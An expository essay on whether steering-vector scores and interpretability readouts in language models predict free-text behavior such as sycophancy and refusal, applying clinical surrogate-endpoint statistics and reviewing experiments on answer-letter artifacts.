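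The mismatch probably arises because the residual stream patch copies everything the donor run has computed up to that layer, including information the lens doesn't read. The comparison comes from one model and one way of pairing the prompts. In another of Mazaheri's experiments, the number of components with significant effects ranged from 15 to 23 out of 42, depending on the pairing. But the results that changed were mostly small effects of individual heads, and the residual stream patch had a large effect under all three pairings Mazaheri tried. The lens also reads a middle layer, so the result is a stronger warning about internal readouts than about logits at the answer.

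### Pathways that normal runs don't use

An intervention can also change the score and the answer together, yet by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied patches that change an activation along one direction only. If v is a direction of length 1, and p(A) and p(B) are the positions of two activations along it, then patching from run A into run B gives

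patched activation = activation(B) + (p(A) − p(B)) · v

Patching along v could change the output even if v doesn't represent what differs between the two prompts, because v may combine two unrelated directions. Along the "disconnected" direction, the activations differ between the prompts, but the difference doesn't affect anything later in the model. Along the "dormant" direction, the activations are the same for both prompts, but a change would affect the output. Suppose v is the sum of these two directions divided by √2. If the activations differ by 6 along the disconnected direction, the patch moves the activation by 3 along each of the two. Only the movement along the dormant direction changes the output, and neither prompt would have caused that movement.

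Researchers can easily find such directions by accident, because some methods search for the direction whose patch best produces the desired output. In the task with John and Mary, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests, so the method's results aren't always misleading. They think patches to the residual stream are less likely to produce this illusion.

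*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares activations before and after three popular kinds of intervention and finds that all three move them away from the natural distribution. To see how this can happen, suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but an intervention that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside.

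They also built a small network in which this matters. The network assigns an input to class A if the total activity of three units is above zero. Class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and class B inputs activate none of the three. The researchers added the average difference between the two classes to the class B inputs, much as in steering. The network then assigned both of these inputs to class A. For one of them, the entire total of 0.5 came from the third unit, which no natural input activates. When the researchers moved the altered activations back into the natural range for class A, the effect disappeared.

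In an extended version of this network, the same change produces class A as intended for one range of context values. For a slightly higher range, it makes the network choose an unrelated class C, which it would not have chosen without the intervention. A researcher who tested only the first range would see the intervention succeed with no side effects. A steering vector could likewise pass a test on multiple-choice questions but also alter the model's behavior in untested conversations.

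What these results imply depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that a vector reduces flattery, the vector need not use a natural pathway, as long as replies are less flattering across the conversations that matter. If the claim is about how the model normally produces flattery, a dormant pathway undermines it even when the replies change. If the researcher relies on a score, an unnatural activation may break the link between score and behavior that held in unmodified runs. The same score would then correspond to different behavior with and without the intervention, which violates Prentice's criterion.

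Grant and colleagues consider some unnatural activations harmless, because a change that no later layer responds to can't affect the output. They also added a penalty to the search for directions, which brought activations in a Llama-based model closer to natural ones without losing accuracy. But they have no reliable way to tell which unnatural activations are harmful.

### Prediction without control

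A readout can also predict behavior well in unmodified runs and still be a poor place to intervene. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b navigated a grid described in text. It had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it reasoned in writing before each move. In three failures, the model chose a direction blocked by a wall, even though it correctly answered in a separate query that the wall was there.

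The researchers stopped the model at various points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. They then trained a readout on the activations at up to 12 of the latest reasoning tokens to predict how decisive the model was, meaning how strongly its probabilities favored one move. On new data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the model's actual decisiveness. A baseline that used the length of the reasoning reached 0.64, so using the activations raised the correlation by only 0.13.

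Changing the activations at the same place had little effect on the move. Adding a steering vector for a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of equal size. Patching a small subspace from another run never produced the intended move. Patching the full activations of all 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

Changing the written reasoning worked far better. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to the suggested move if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

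The model may still use the information in those activations, even though the patches failed. Okcu and colleagues tested only some layers and kinds of edit, and the model may hold the same information elsewhere. The edits were also meant to change which move the model made, whereas the readout predicted how decided it was. A more direct test would intervene to raise or lower the predicted decisiveness, then measure whether the model actually became more or less decided.

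## Predicting effects across interventions

A test of one intervention can show that a readout tracked the behavior under that intervention. A researcher with a new steering vector needs to know whether the readout will track the behavior under that vector too, and one way to find out is to look at many earlier interventions. Biostatisticians began doing this for drugs in the 1990s. They collected trials that had measured both the surrogate and the target outcome, and checked whether larger effects on one went with larger effects on the other. *Meta-analysis for the evaluation of potential surrogate markers* (Daniels and Hughes, 1997) proposed an early version of this method.

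### Two R-squared values

Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, worked with single trials and proposed replacing the proportion explained with two numbers. The first is the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on the target outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. The second is the correlation between the surrogate and target outcome across patients, after adjusting for treatment. In two ovarian cancer trials, a drug combination had a relative effect of 0.65, with time to progression as the surrogate and survival as the target. A researcher could multiply a new drug's effect on progression by 0.65 to predict its effect on survival. But this prediction uses a line drawn through the origin and a single point, and one trial can't show whether other drugs lie on the same line.

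Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, extended both numbers to several trials. In each trial, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, ΔS, and its effect on the target outcome, ΔY. In its simpler form, the trial-level R² is then

trial-level R² = cov(ΔS, ΔY)² / (var(ΔS) · var(ΔY))

with the covariance and variances taken across trials. It is 1 if all the pairs of effects lie on a sloping straight line, and 0 if the effects on the surrogate are no help in a linear prediction of the effects on the target outcome.

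The individual-level R² has the same form, but each data point is a patient. The researchers subtract the average surrogate and target outcomes for patients in the same trial on the same treatment from each patient's own outcomes. They then square the correlation between the two sets of differences.

Buyse and colleagues' main example uses four trials with 1,194 ovarian cancer patients, which compared two drug combinations. The surrogate was the logarithm of the time until the cancer progressed, and the target outcome was the logarithm of survival time. Four trials were too few, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate unit, giving 50 units. The trial-level R² was 0.94 and the individual-level R² was 0.89, and they accepted time to progression as a surrogate for survival in advanced ovarian cancer. Yet every unit compared the same two treatments, so the high trial-level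 value is weak evidence about a drug that works differently. They call it a "leap of faith" to assume that a new treatment will follow the old relationship.

In their other example, the surrogate was the change in patients' vision after six months of treatment for an eye disease, and the target outcome was the change after a year. The trial-level R² was 0.69 and the individual-level R² was 0.48, which they considered too low.

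### When the two levels disagree

Some breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery, and sometimes no cancer remains in the tissue the surgeon removes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 such patients. Patients with no remaining cancer had later events, such as recurrence or death, at less than half the rate of the other patients (a ratio of 0.44). But the trial-level R² was only 0.03 (confidence interval 0 to 0.25), so knowing how much a treatment raised the share of patients with no remaining cancer was almost no help in predicting whether it would delay recurrence.

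Buyse and colleagues give three possible reasons. Two of them, confounding and direct effects of the treatment, can also cause the surrogate paradox. The third is that doctors may respond to the surrogate by treating patients more aggressively when some cancer remains. If the extra treatment helps those patients, it can hide the benefit of a better first treatment. Experiments on language models rarely have this problem, since researchers don't usually change a steering vector partway through a reply in response to a logit.

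Schultzberg (2026) proves in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that trial-level surrogacy is logically independent of Prentice's criterion. In the paper's setting, teams that change a product built on a language model can score the change quickly with an eval, an automated test of the model's outputs, or slowly with an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version. The eval is the surrogate, and users' behavior in the A/B test is the target outcome.

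The proof constructs two cases. In one, the treatment changes the surrogate by ΔS, and each unit of the surrogate changes the outcome by b. The outcome depends on the treatment only through the surrogate, so Prentice's criterion holds within every intervention. Four kinds of intervention are equally common:

| Effect on the surrogate, ΔS | Outcome per unit of surrogate, b | Effect on the outcome, ΔY |
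|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

The trial-level R² is zero, and an intervention has a 50% chance of improving the outcome whether it raises the surrogate by 1 or by 2.

In the other case, the treatment adds the same amount to the surrogate and to the outcome, and each also contains its own random noise:

S = ΔS · T + noise, Y = ΔS · T + separate noise

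Now the effect on the surrogate always equals the effect on the outcome, so the trial-level R² is 1. Within a treatment group, however, only the two unrelated noise terms vary, so the individual-level R² is 0. Prentice's criterion also fails, because a treated and an untreated person with the same surrogate value have different expected outcomes.

The table's example, in which the relationship reverses from one intervention to the next, is contrived, but in the breast cancer trials a strong association across patients coexisted with almost none across trials. The case with separate noises matters for language models because a readout may correlate poorly with flattery from prompt to prompt and still predict which vectors reduce flattery on average. Researchers who discard such a readout because of the poor correlation could lose a useful surrogate.

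Statisticians disagree about how much individual-level evidence should count. Buyse and colleagues (2000) require high values at both the individual and trial levels, because they take an association across patients as a sign of a causal link. According to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, agencies that decide which treatments to pay for give the most weight to trial-level evidence. Trial-level evidence is more relevant for predicting the effect of a new intervention.

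### The surrogate threshold effect

The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the target outcome. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed it in *Surrogate threshold effect* because researchers can't work out from an R² of 0.7 how large the effect on the surrogate has to be. The new measure is in the surrogate's own units. Verbal grades have the same limitation as R². *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, for example, rates values above 0.5 as good and values above 0.9 as excellent.

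To find the threshold, researchers fit a line through the pairs of effects from past trials and draw 95% prediction limits around it. These limits mark the range where a new trial's effect on the target outcome should fall. The threshold is the point where this range stops including zero.

Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, calculated this threshold from ten trials in early disease and ten in advanced disease. In early disease, it was a 7% reduction in the rate of recurrence or death. A new treatment with a smaller effect might still prolong survival, but researchers couldn't predict this with confidence. The 7% figure applies when they know the new treatment's effect on the surrogate exactly. If they have only an estimate, its whole confidence interval must lie beyond 7%.

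In advanced disease, the correlation between the two effects was 0.99 and the threshold was a 14% reduction in the rate of progression or death. Both depended heavily on one 150-patient trial with unusually large effects. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.74 and the threshold rose to 23%. Such relationships can also weaken over time. The 2022 review by Buyse and colleagues reports a trial-level R² of 0.98 from ten older trials in advanced colorectal cancer and 0.46 from a later analysis of 22 trials. In the older trials, patients had fewer treatment options after their cancer progressed.

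With very few interventions, the trial-level R² can be high but meaningless. For example, the effects of Mazaheri's three patches on the readout and on the answer margin have an R² of 0.96. But the line fitted to these three points implies that a patch with no effect on the readout would lower the margin by about 19, which is implausible.

### Removing the noise from past results

Schultzberg turns the threshold into a rule for deciding what to do with a new change to a product. A team first has to learn the relationship from past changes, and it has only noisy estimates of both effects. Noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is:

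observed R² = κ(S) · κ(Y) · true R²

Each κ is a reliability, the variance of the true effects divided by that variance plus the variance of the noise.

Schultzberg's running example is an invented customer support agent. Its eval measures the share of replies that resolve a ticket correctly, and its target outcome is the share of customers whose problem is really resolved. All effects are in percentage points. The true effects on the eval have a variance of 4 across changes, and each estimate has a noise variance of 1, so κ(S) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. For the target outcome both variances are 0.09, so κ(Y) = 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the team will observe about

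0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and may wrongly dismiss the eval.

To correct this, the team subtracts the noise variances, which it can estimate from the size of each test. The observed variances are 5 and 0.18, the corrected variances are 4 and 0.09, and the covariance is 0.465. The correction raises R² from 0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24 to 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60. The covariance needs no correction if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated.

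### Ship, test or kill

For a new change, the team first runs only the eval and observes a gain of x points. It ships the change if the probability that the true effect on customers is zero or negative is at most α, a limit chosen in advance. It drops the change if the probability of a positive effect is at most α. Otherwise, it runs an A/B test.

To calculate the risk, Schultzberg assumes that the true effects and the noise follow normal distributions. In the running example, the average change has a true effect of 0.5 points on the eval and 0.05 points on the target outcome. With α at 5%, the shipping threshold follows in five steps:

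1. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the observed eval effects, 0.465 / 5 = 0.093. Each additional point on the eval predicts another 0.093 points on the target outcome.
2. The predicted effect on the target outcome is therefore 0.05 + 0.093 · (x − 0.5).
3. The variance that the eval leaves unexplained is 0.09 − 0.465² / 5 = 0.0468, which gives a standard deviation of 0.216.
4. In a normal distribution, the risk of a value at or below zero is 5% when the mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. The predicted effect must therefore be at least 1.645 × 0.216 = 0.356.
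5. Setting 0.05 + 0.093 · (x − 0.5) equal to 0.356 gives x = 0.5 + 0.306 / 0.093 = 3.79.

The team needs an observed gain of about 3.8 points, more than seven times the average. The same formula gives the risk for smaller gains:

| Observed gain on the eval | Predicted effect on the target outcome | Risk that the true effect is zero or negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 41% |
| 2.0 | 0.19 | 19% |
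| 3.8 | 0.36 | 5% |

A gain of 2 points is twice its standard error, so many researchers would call it statistically significant. It is good evidence that the change improved the eval score, but there is still almost a one in five chance that customers don't benefit.

At this limit, the team ships about 7% of changes, rejects 2.5% and tests the remaining 90%. If it accepts a risk of 10%, the threshold falls to 2.94 points and the team can decide about a fifth of changes without an A/B test. Removing all noise from the new eval result would only lower the 5% threshold to 2.76 points, because the true effects on the eval don't fully determine the true effects on customers. The threshold falls to 2.35 points if that relationship is stronger, with an R² of 0.9, and rises to 6.28 points if it is weaker, with an R² of 0.3.

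Schultzberg also applied the rule to real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. After exclusions, 183 pairs of headlines remained. A language model rated how clearly each headline stated what readers would get, and the target outcome was the share of readers who clicked. The corrected R² was only 0.023. Noise could not have hidden a strong relationship, because the reliabilities were high, at 0.93 and 0.74. At a risk of 10%, the shipping threshold was a gain of 134 points on a scale with a maximum of 100, so the rule required an A/B test for all 183 changes.

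This is a fairly easy test, since clarity differs from clicks and a vague headline may attract more clicks. But it shows that precise measurement doesn't make a surrogate valid, and that the rule can reject a bad one. The rule is less safe when its normality assumption fails because some changes belong to a hidden group in which the eval predicts little. In one simulation, where a fifth of the changes came from such a group, the estimate of R² was nearly right, but 26% of the shipped changes had no benefit or did harm, against a limit of 10%.

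### Why the rule needs audits

Once a team uses the rule, it stops measuring the target outcome for changes it ships or rejects based on the eval alone. If large gains on the eval stop helping customers, the remaining A/B tests may not reveal it, since they cover only changes with moderate effects on the eval.

Schultzberg simulated such a break. From a certain point on, true eval gains above 2 points brought smaller and smaller benefits to customers, as could happen if developers learned to satisfy the eval without improving the product. The share of shipped changes that had no benefit or did harm rose to 31%, above the 10% limit. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

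The remedy is to run A/B tests anyway on a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship. When the simulated team tested 40% of these changes, it detected the break in 96% of runs. The sample must be random, because a team that tests only the changes it already doubts will learn little about the others.

Statistical checks on existing data are not a reliable alternative. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) analyzed a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. An estimate based on a surrogate was off by about 25%, and its 95% confidence interval contained the right value only 7% of the time. A check for this kind of failure flagged a problem in 11% of the random splits of the data.

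### What counts as one intervention

For experiments on model internals, each data point would be one intervention, defined by its vector or patch, its layer, its strength and the model. Each intervention contributes a pair of effects, which in the sycophancy example are the change in the average A/B logit difference and the change in the rate of flattery in free text. Whether a drop of 2 in the logit difference is large depends on a threshold, which researchers can estimate only from other vectors.

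Both effects need standard errors. Suppose the unsteered model flatters users in about half its replies, and researchers judge 500 replies with the vector and 500 without it. The change in the rate then has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the true effects of different vectors have a standard deviation of 5 points, κ(Y) is 25 / (25 + 10), or about 0.71. The logit difference is usually much less noisy, but it still has some noise because another set of questions would give a slightly different average. LLM judges can add errors that larger samples don't remove.

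Researchers should also measure the two effects on different prompts, so that the errors are independent. In Schultzberg's simulations, where the true R² was 0.60, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors raised the average estimate from 0.61 to 0.98. Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, give a related example from unmodified models. They scored how much the first 50 characters of two models' replies differed. The score almost perfectly matched a keyword test of those same characters for disagreement about whether to refuse (0.985, where 0.5 is chance), but it reached only 0.592 against judgments of the complete replies. Researchers can still compare score and reply on the same prompt to find the prompts on which a vector fails, but they should not use those data to estimate the trial-level R².

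### Which interventions are comparable

The rule assumes that past and new interventions come from one class with a common relationship between the two effects. Schultzberg shows how mixing classes can create a relationship that exists in none of them. Suppose the two effects are unrelated within each of two equally large classes, where both have a variance of 1. In one class both effects average −3, and in the other both average +3. Across all the interventions, the covariance is 9 and each variance is 10, so

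R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

Steering experiments can easily produce this pattern. Researchers often add a vector in one set of runs and subtract it in another. If they count these as two interventions, the score and the behavior will tend to rise together in one set and fall together in the other. The high R² then shows that the score distinguishes adding from subtracting, but not that it identifies which of two vectors reduces flattery more, which is usually what a researcher wants to know. Mixing very weak and very strong steering has a similar effect.

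A class can also be too narrow. If all its vectors have nearly the same effect, there is too little variation to estimate a relationship. Based on their colorectal cancer analysis, Buyse and colleagues recommended including treatments of different kinds and strengths and checking whether the relationship is the same for each.

A reasonable starting class for language models might be vectors made with the contrastive recipe and added at a single layer to reduce sycophancy in chat models. Ablations and patches should start as separate classes, since Mazaheri's patches had very different effects on the answer for nearly the same readout. Researchers could merge classes if their fitted lines turned out to be similar. They should define the classes before looking at the results, or they could keep regrouping the interventions until the R² was high.

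### Many settings of one vector

A single vector can supply hundreds of data points, one for each combination of layer and strength, but they are not hundreds of independent interventions. Suppose a study has 10 vectors with 30 settings each, and the effects of different settings of one vector correlate at 0.8. The usual formula for the effective sample size of an average gives

300 / (1 + 29 × 0.8) ≈ 12

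The study has little more information than if it had tested each vector once. Vectors from the same model also resemble each other, because they act on the same layers and the same training shaped the model's responses to all of them.

Interventions on one model often also share an unsteered baseline. If the unsteered replies in the sample happen to be unusually flattering, every vector will seem to reduce flattery. Medical researchers have the same problem with trials that compare two treatments with one control group. *Heterogeneity of progression-free survival surrogacy by sex in randomized trials testing immunotherapy* counts such a trial as two comparisons and uses the control group in both. With a language model, researchers can easily avoid the problem by generating new unsteered replies for each vector.

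The dependence within a model is harder to remove. Researchers can account for it by resampling whole models when calculating confidence intervals, and by testing predictions on models they left out when fitting the line. If the relationship holds only within each model, they need a new set of paired effects for every model they study.

### Choosing a layer by its score

Researchers often try many layers and strengths, then report the setting that moves the surrogate furthest. That setting's lead is partly due to luck. If a team in Schultzberg's example tried 20 independent changes, the best would show an average gain of about 4.7 points on the eval, of which about 0.8 would be noise. The rule already allows for this because its slope is estimated from noisy results, which makes it flatter. Researchers who don't use such a rule can measure the chosen setting again on new questions.

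A setting may score well because it changes the mechanism behind the behavior, or because it changes something that affects only the score, such as how the model handles answer letters. Choosing the highest score favors both kinds of change, and testing on new questions doesn't fix this. A search over directions, like the ones that found dormant pathways, can favor changes that affect only the score even more strongly. A relationship learned from randomly chosen layers may therefore not hold for layers chosen by their scores. Researchers should treat settings chosen this way as a separate class, and select the past interventions by the same procedure as the new one.

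Building the set of past interventions from published successes would also be a mistake. Suppose the true effects on both measures have a variance of 1, the noise variances are 0.5 and the true R² is 0.6. If a team keeps only interventions with an above-average score, the variance of the observed scores falls from 1.5 to about 0.55. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.5 leaves 0.05, too little to be consistent with the covariance. Schultzberg's method then has to adjust the numbers and reports an R² of 1. A correction exists, but it requires knowing how the team selected the interventions. Researchers should therefore keep the results for every setting they try, including the ones they reject.

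### The study that is missing

No one appears to have published a large dataset that pairs each intervention's effect on a language model's readouts with its effect on free-text behavior, though one may exist under another description. The closest studies test whether some property of a vector or layer predicts how well steering works. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a measure of how strongly a vector favors the intended token. The measure's rank correlation with steering success was between 0.63 and 0.92 across layers and between 0.86 and 0.91 across concepts. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that the distance between a model's activations on positive and negative examples did not predict steering quality across 50 behaviors. These studies don't estimate trial-level surrogacy, because a surrogate outcome is a result of the intervention and researchers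 can measure these properties without intervening. Other work, such as Raj's on three behaviors, measures effects on both readouts and free-text behavior, but for too few independent interventions to fit a reliable line relating the two.

A study of sycophancy could use ten open chat models and 20 contrastive vectors per model, each built from a different set of questions. For each of the 200 vectors, the researchers would pick one layer and one strength at random, within a range that keeps the model's replies coherent. They would measure the A/B logit difference on one set of questions and judge free replies to 500 other prompts, with and without the vector. That makes 200,000 replies, or about 40 million tokens at 200 tokens per reply.

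The researchers would then correct for noise, estimate the trial-level R² and the threshold, and test the predictions on models they had left out. In Schultzberg's simulations with 200 independent interventions, a true R² of 0.5 and noise variances half the size of the true variances, the typical error in R² was about 0.11. The estimate would be less precise with vectors from only ten models. In a second part of the study, the researchers would choose each layer by its A/B score to see whether the same line still fits. If other teams later relied on the threshold, they could audit a random sample of their own vectors by generating and judging free text, which is far easier than running a clinical trial.

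The same design would require many more conversations for rare behaviors. If a model deceives its users in one in 10,000 conversations, researchers need about 250,000 conversations with each vector, and as many without it, to measure the rate to within a fifth of its value. For 200 vectors, that is 100 million conversations. Researchers could study a more common form of deception instead, but would then have to assume that the relationship also holds for the rare one.

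## Steering scores and open-ended behavior

A few smaller experiments have scored steering vectors on both multiple-choice questions and free text. Most use contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues introduced. These experiments cover too few independent vectors to estimate trial-level surrogacy, but they show where the two measures disagree and, in some cases, why.

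### How answer letters get into a steering vector

If h⁺(i) and h⁻(i) are a model's activations for the i-th pair of prompts, with and without the behavior, the CAA vector from N pairs is

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺(i) − h⁻(i))

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that no other fixed vector brings the h⁻ activations closer to their partners in average squared distance. This result is about activations, so it doesn't guarantee any effect on behavior. It also leaves out prompts on which the model already shows the behavior. When Im and Li steered Llama 2 7B toward seven behaviors, they looked separately at questions where the unsteered model already preferred the matching answer. On these questions, steering lowered the average probability of that answer for every behavior, by 7 to 53 percentage points, even though its overall effect was positive. Braun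 (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also finds that the effects of CAA vectors vary from one question to the next.

In the standard recipe, the two prompts in a pair end in different answer letters, so their activations differ in the letter as well as in the behavior. Suppose the behavior contributes b to the difference and the contrast between A and B contributes l. The difference is then b + l when A is the matching answer and b − l when B is. If A is the matching answer in a share p of the questions, the vector is

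v = b + (2p − 1) · l

The letter term cancels when the letters are evenly mixed. If the matching answer is always A, the vector is b + l, and a test that uses the same letters can't separate the two parts because both raise the score of A. A vector with no behavioral part would pass this test, even on new questions.

### Relabeling the answers

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions with fixed answer letters, then changed the letters. Their main questions come from NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviors in particular settings as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. When building the vectors, they always listed taboo as A, normal as B and expected as C, and recorded the activation at the end of the prompt, just before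 the model answered. A vector from taboo to expected may therefore reflect how the model classifies the behavior, or only that it is about to write C instead of A.

Gao and colleagues then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. For example, A might now mean expected, B taboo and C normal. The vector from taboo to expected should then raise A relative to B if it encodes the meaning, or C relative to A if it encodes the letters. They measured both changes in log-probability and subtracted the effects of random vectors of equal length. The table gives averages over the three possible pairs of labels and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

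| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Shift toward the original letter | Shift toward the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

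The shift toward the original letter was larger under all five new labelings. Under two of them, steering toward a meaning moved the score away from that meaning. A study that kept the original letters would have reported an effect of 4.63 and could not have revealed the problem.

In a larger test, Gao and colleagues also changed the order of the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect followed the identifier more than the row. It also shrank with the new identifiers, from 4.68 to 0.97 and 0.32 in Mistral 7B, so most of it was specific to the letters A, B and C. In three of the models, the effect again followed the letter more than the meaning, but in Qwen2.5 7B it followed the meaning more (2.20 versus 1.55).

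Gao and colleagues checked whether the models could handle the new labels by asking them which identifier stood for which label, and kept only the settings in which a model answered reliably. The letter effect was still larger, by 0.43, when they also restricted the analysis to pairs that a model had classified correctly under all six labelings. But the models got only about half the answers right on the task, when guessing would get a third, so the vectors may have carried little meaning because the models had little of it to encode.

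### The part of the vector that moves the letters

To find out where the letter effect came from, Gao and colleagues computed how the logit difference between two letters responds to a small change in the activation. For each training prompt, this gives a gradient, the direction in which the difference rises fastest. Between 4 and 16 dimensions, depending on the model, were enough to capture at least 90% of these gradients. They split each steering vector into a part inside this small space and a part at right angles to it. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to that of the whole vector:

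|v|² = |v(inside)|² + |v(outside)|²

The inside part had 15.4% of the full vector's squared length, or about 39% of its length, and reproduced 96.3% of the letter effect by itself. The outside part had the other 84.6% of the squared length and reproduced 1.0% of the effect. Gao and colleagues also made a vector by averaging the gradients instead of using the CAA recipe. At the same length as the CAA vector, it had about twice the letter effect.

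The outside part alone did not control the meaning. It moved the probability toward the intended meaning by only 0.006, compared with 0.018 for the full vector. Recording the activations at the end of the scenario, before the model saw the options, didn't help either. The letter effect fell by 98%, but the effect on meaning also stayed close to zero.

### Where meaning wins

These vectors acted at about three quarters of each model's depth, where the letter effect was larger than the meaning effect by 0.24 in probability. When Gao and colleagues moved the vectors to half depth, keeping their length the same, the meaning effect was larger by 0.06. Researchers often steer nearer the middle. Im and Li used layer 13 of a 32-layer model, and Raj, who chose layers by their effect on behavior scores, steered at between 35% and 52% of the depth in three models out of four. The letter effect may therefore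 be weaker relative to the meaning effect in typical CAA experiments than in this one.

The result also depends on the task and the model. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the average over four models favored the letter under all five new labelings, while Qwen favored the meaning each time. On Social Chemistry 101, a set of actions to classify as bad, OK or good, the average favored the meaning every time. But Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models at earlier layers in that test, so the choice of layer may explain this result just as well as the task.

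Their remedy, which follows from the formula for v, was to build a vector under each of the six labelings and average them, so that the letter terms largely cancel. With the averaged vector, three of the four models followed the meaning more than the letter, but Mistral still slightly favored the letter. The score with the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, while the score for the written-out words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" rose from 2.85 to 3.91. A researcher who chose between the two vectors by their original A/B/C scores would have picked the one with less control over the meaning.

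### The same vectors in free text

Gao and colleagues also tested the published CAA vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy on Llama 2 7B and 13B. Three LLM judges rated 918 free-text replies from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the median rating. On 180 of the replies, the median correlated at 0.93 with ratings from people who didn't know which replies came from a steered model. The table shows the change from the unsteered model after adding each vector, with 95% confidence intervals.

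| Behavior | Model | Multiple choice, strength 1 | Free text, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 (2.26 to 3.38) | +0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 (2.86 to 4.84) | +2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 (2.03 to 3.56) | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 (2.90 to 4.70) | +0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 (−1.17 to 0.58) | +1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |
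| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 (−1.25 to −0.08) | +0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |

Averaged over the two models, hallucination rose on both measures, by 1.60 points in free text. Refusal rose on multiple choice but fell by 0.13 in free text. Sycophancy fell by 0.48 on multiple choice but rose by 1.11 in free text. A team that relied on the multiple-choice score would have accepted the refusal vector and rejected the sycophancy vector, although of the two, only the sycophancy vector changed the free-text replies as intended.

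Only the signs of the effects can be compared, not their sizes, because the multiple-choice column is in units of log-likelihood and the free-text column is in points from a judge. The steering strengths also differ between the two tests. For refusal, the free-text test used the greater strength and showed no clear effect, so it is unlikely that the vector was too weak there. For sycophancy, the change of sign could come partly from the difference in strength, since Gao and colleagues didn't score multiple choice at strength 2. The reversal also comes from combining the models, because the fall on multiple choice is clear only in the 13B model and the rise in free text is clear only in the 7B model.

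When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, the hallucination and refusal vectors kept between 94% and 110% of their effects, so these scores followed the content of the answers, and the answer letters don't explain the gap for refusal. More likely, the replies had little room to change. Scores from GPT-5.1, one of the three judges, showed no change in refusal, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0. In Im and Li's free-text test of refusal on Llama 2 7B, replies scored 10 out of 10 with a CAA vector added and 9.6 with it subtracted. If a model already refuses nearly every test prompt, a vector can keep raising the logit of the refusing answer without changing what the model writes.

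### Effects that hold on new questions but not in text

Raj's experiment covered four models and seven behaviors. Raj chose a layer and strength for each vector using one set of multiple-choice questions, then tested the vectors with the same settings on another set. The probability of the intended answer moved by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the first set and 12.4 on the second. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. In seven of eight cases, the hallucination vectors also moved answers in the intended direction on two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

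These results are sound by the usual standards. Raj then gave the steered models 24 free-text prompts for each of three behaviors, and an LLM judge rated the replies from 0 to 4.

| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions, and it moved more on questions about language research than on political ones. Adding the refusal vector again failed to raise refusal. Hallucination rose by about the same amount whether Raj added or subtracted the hallucination vector, so the result would have looked like a small success if Raj had only added it. The cause of both increases may be that any disturbance makes the model less accurate.

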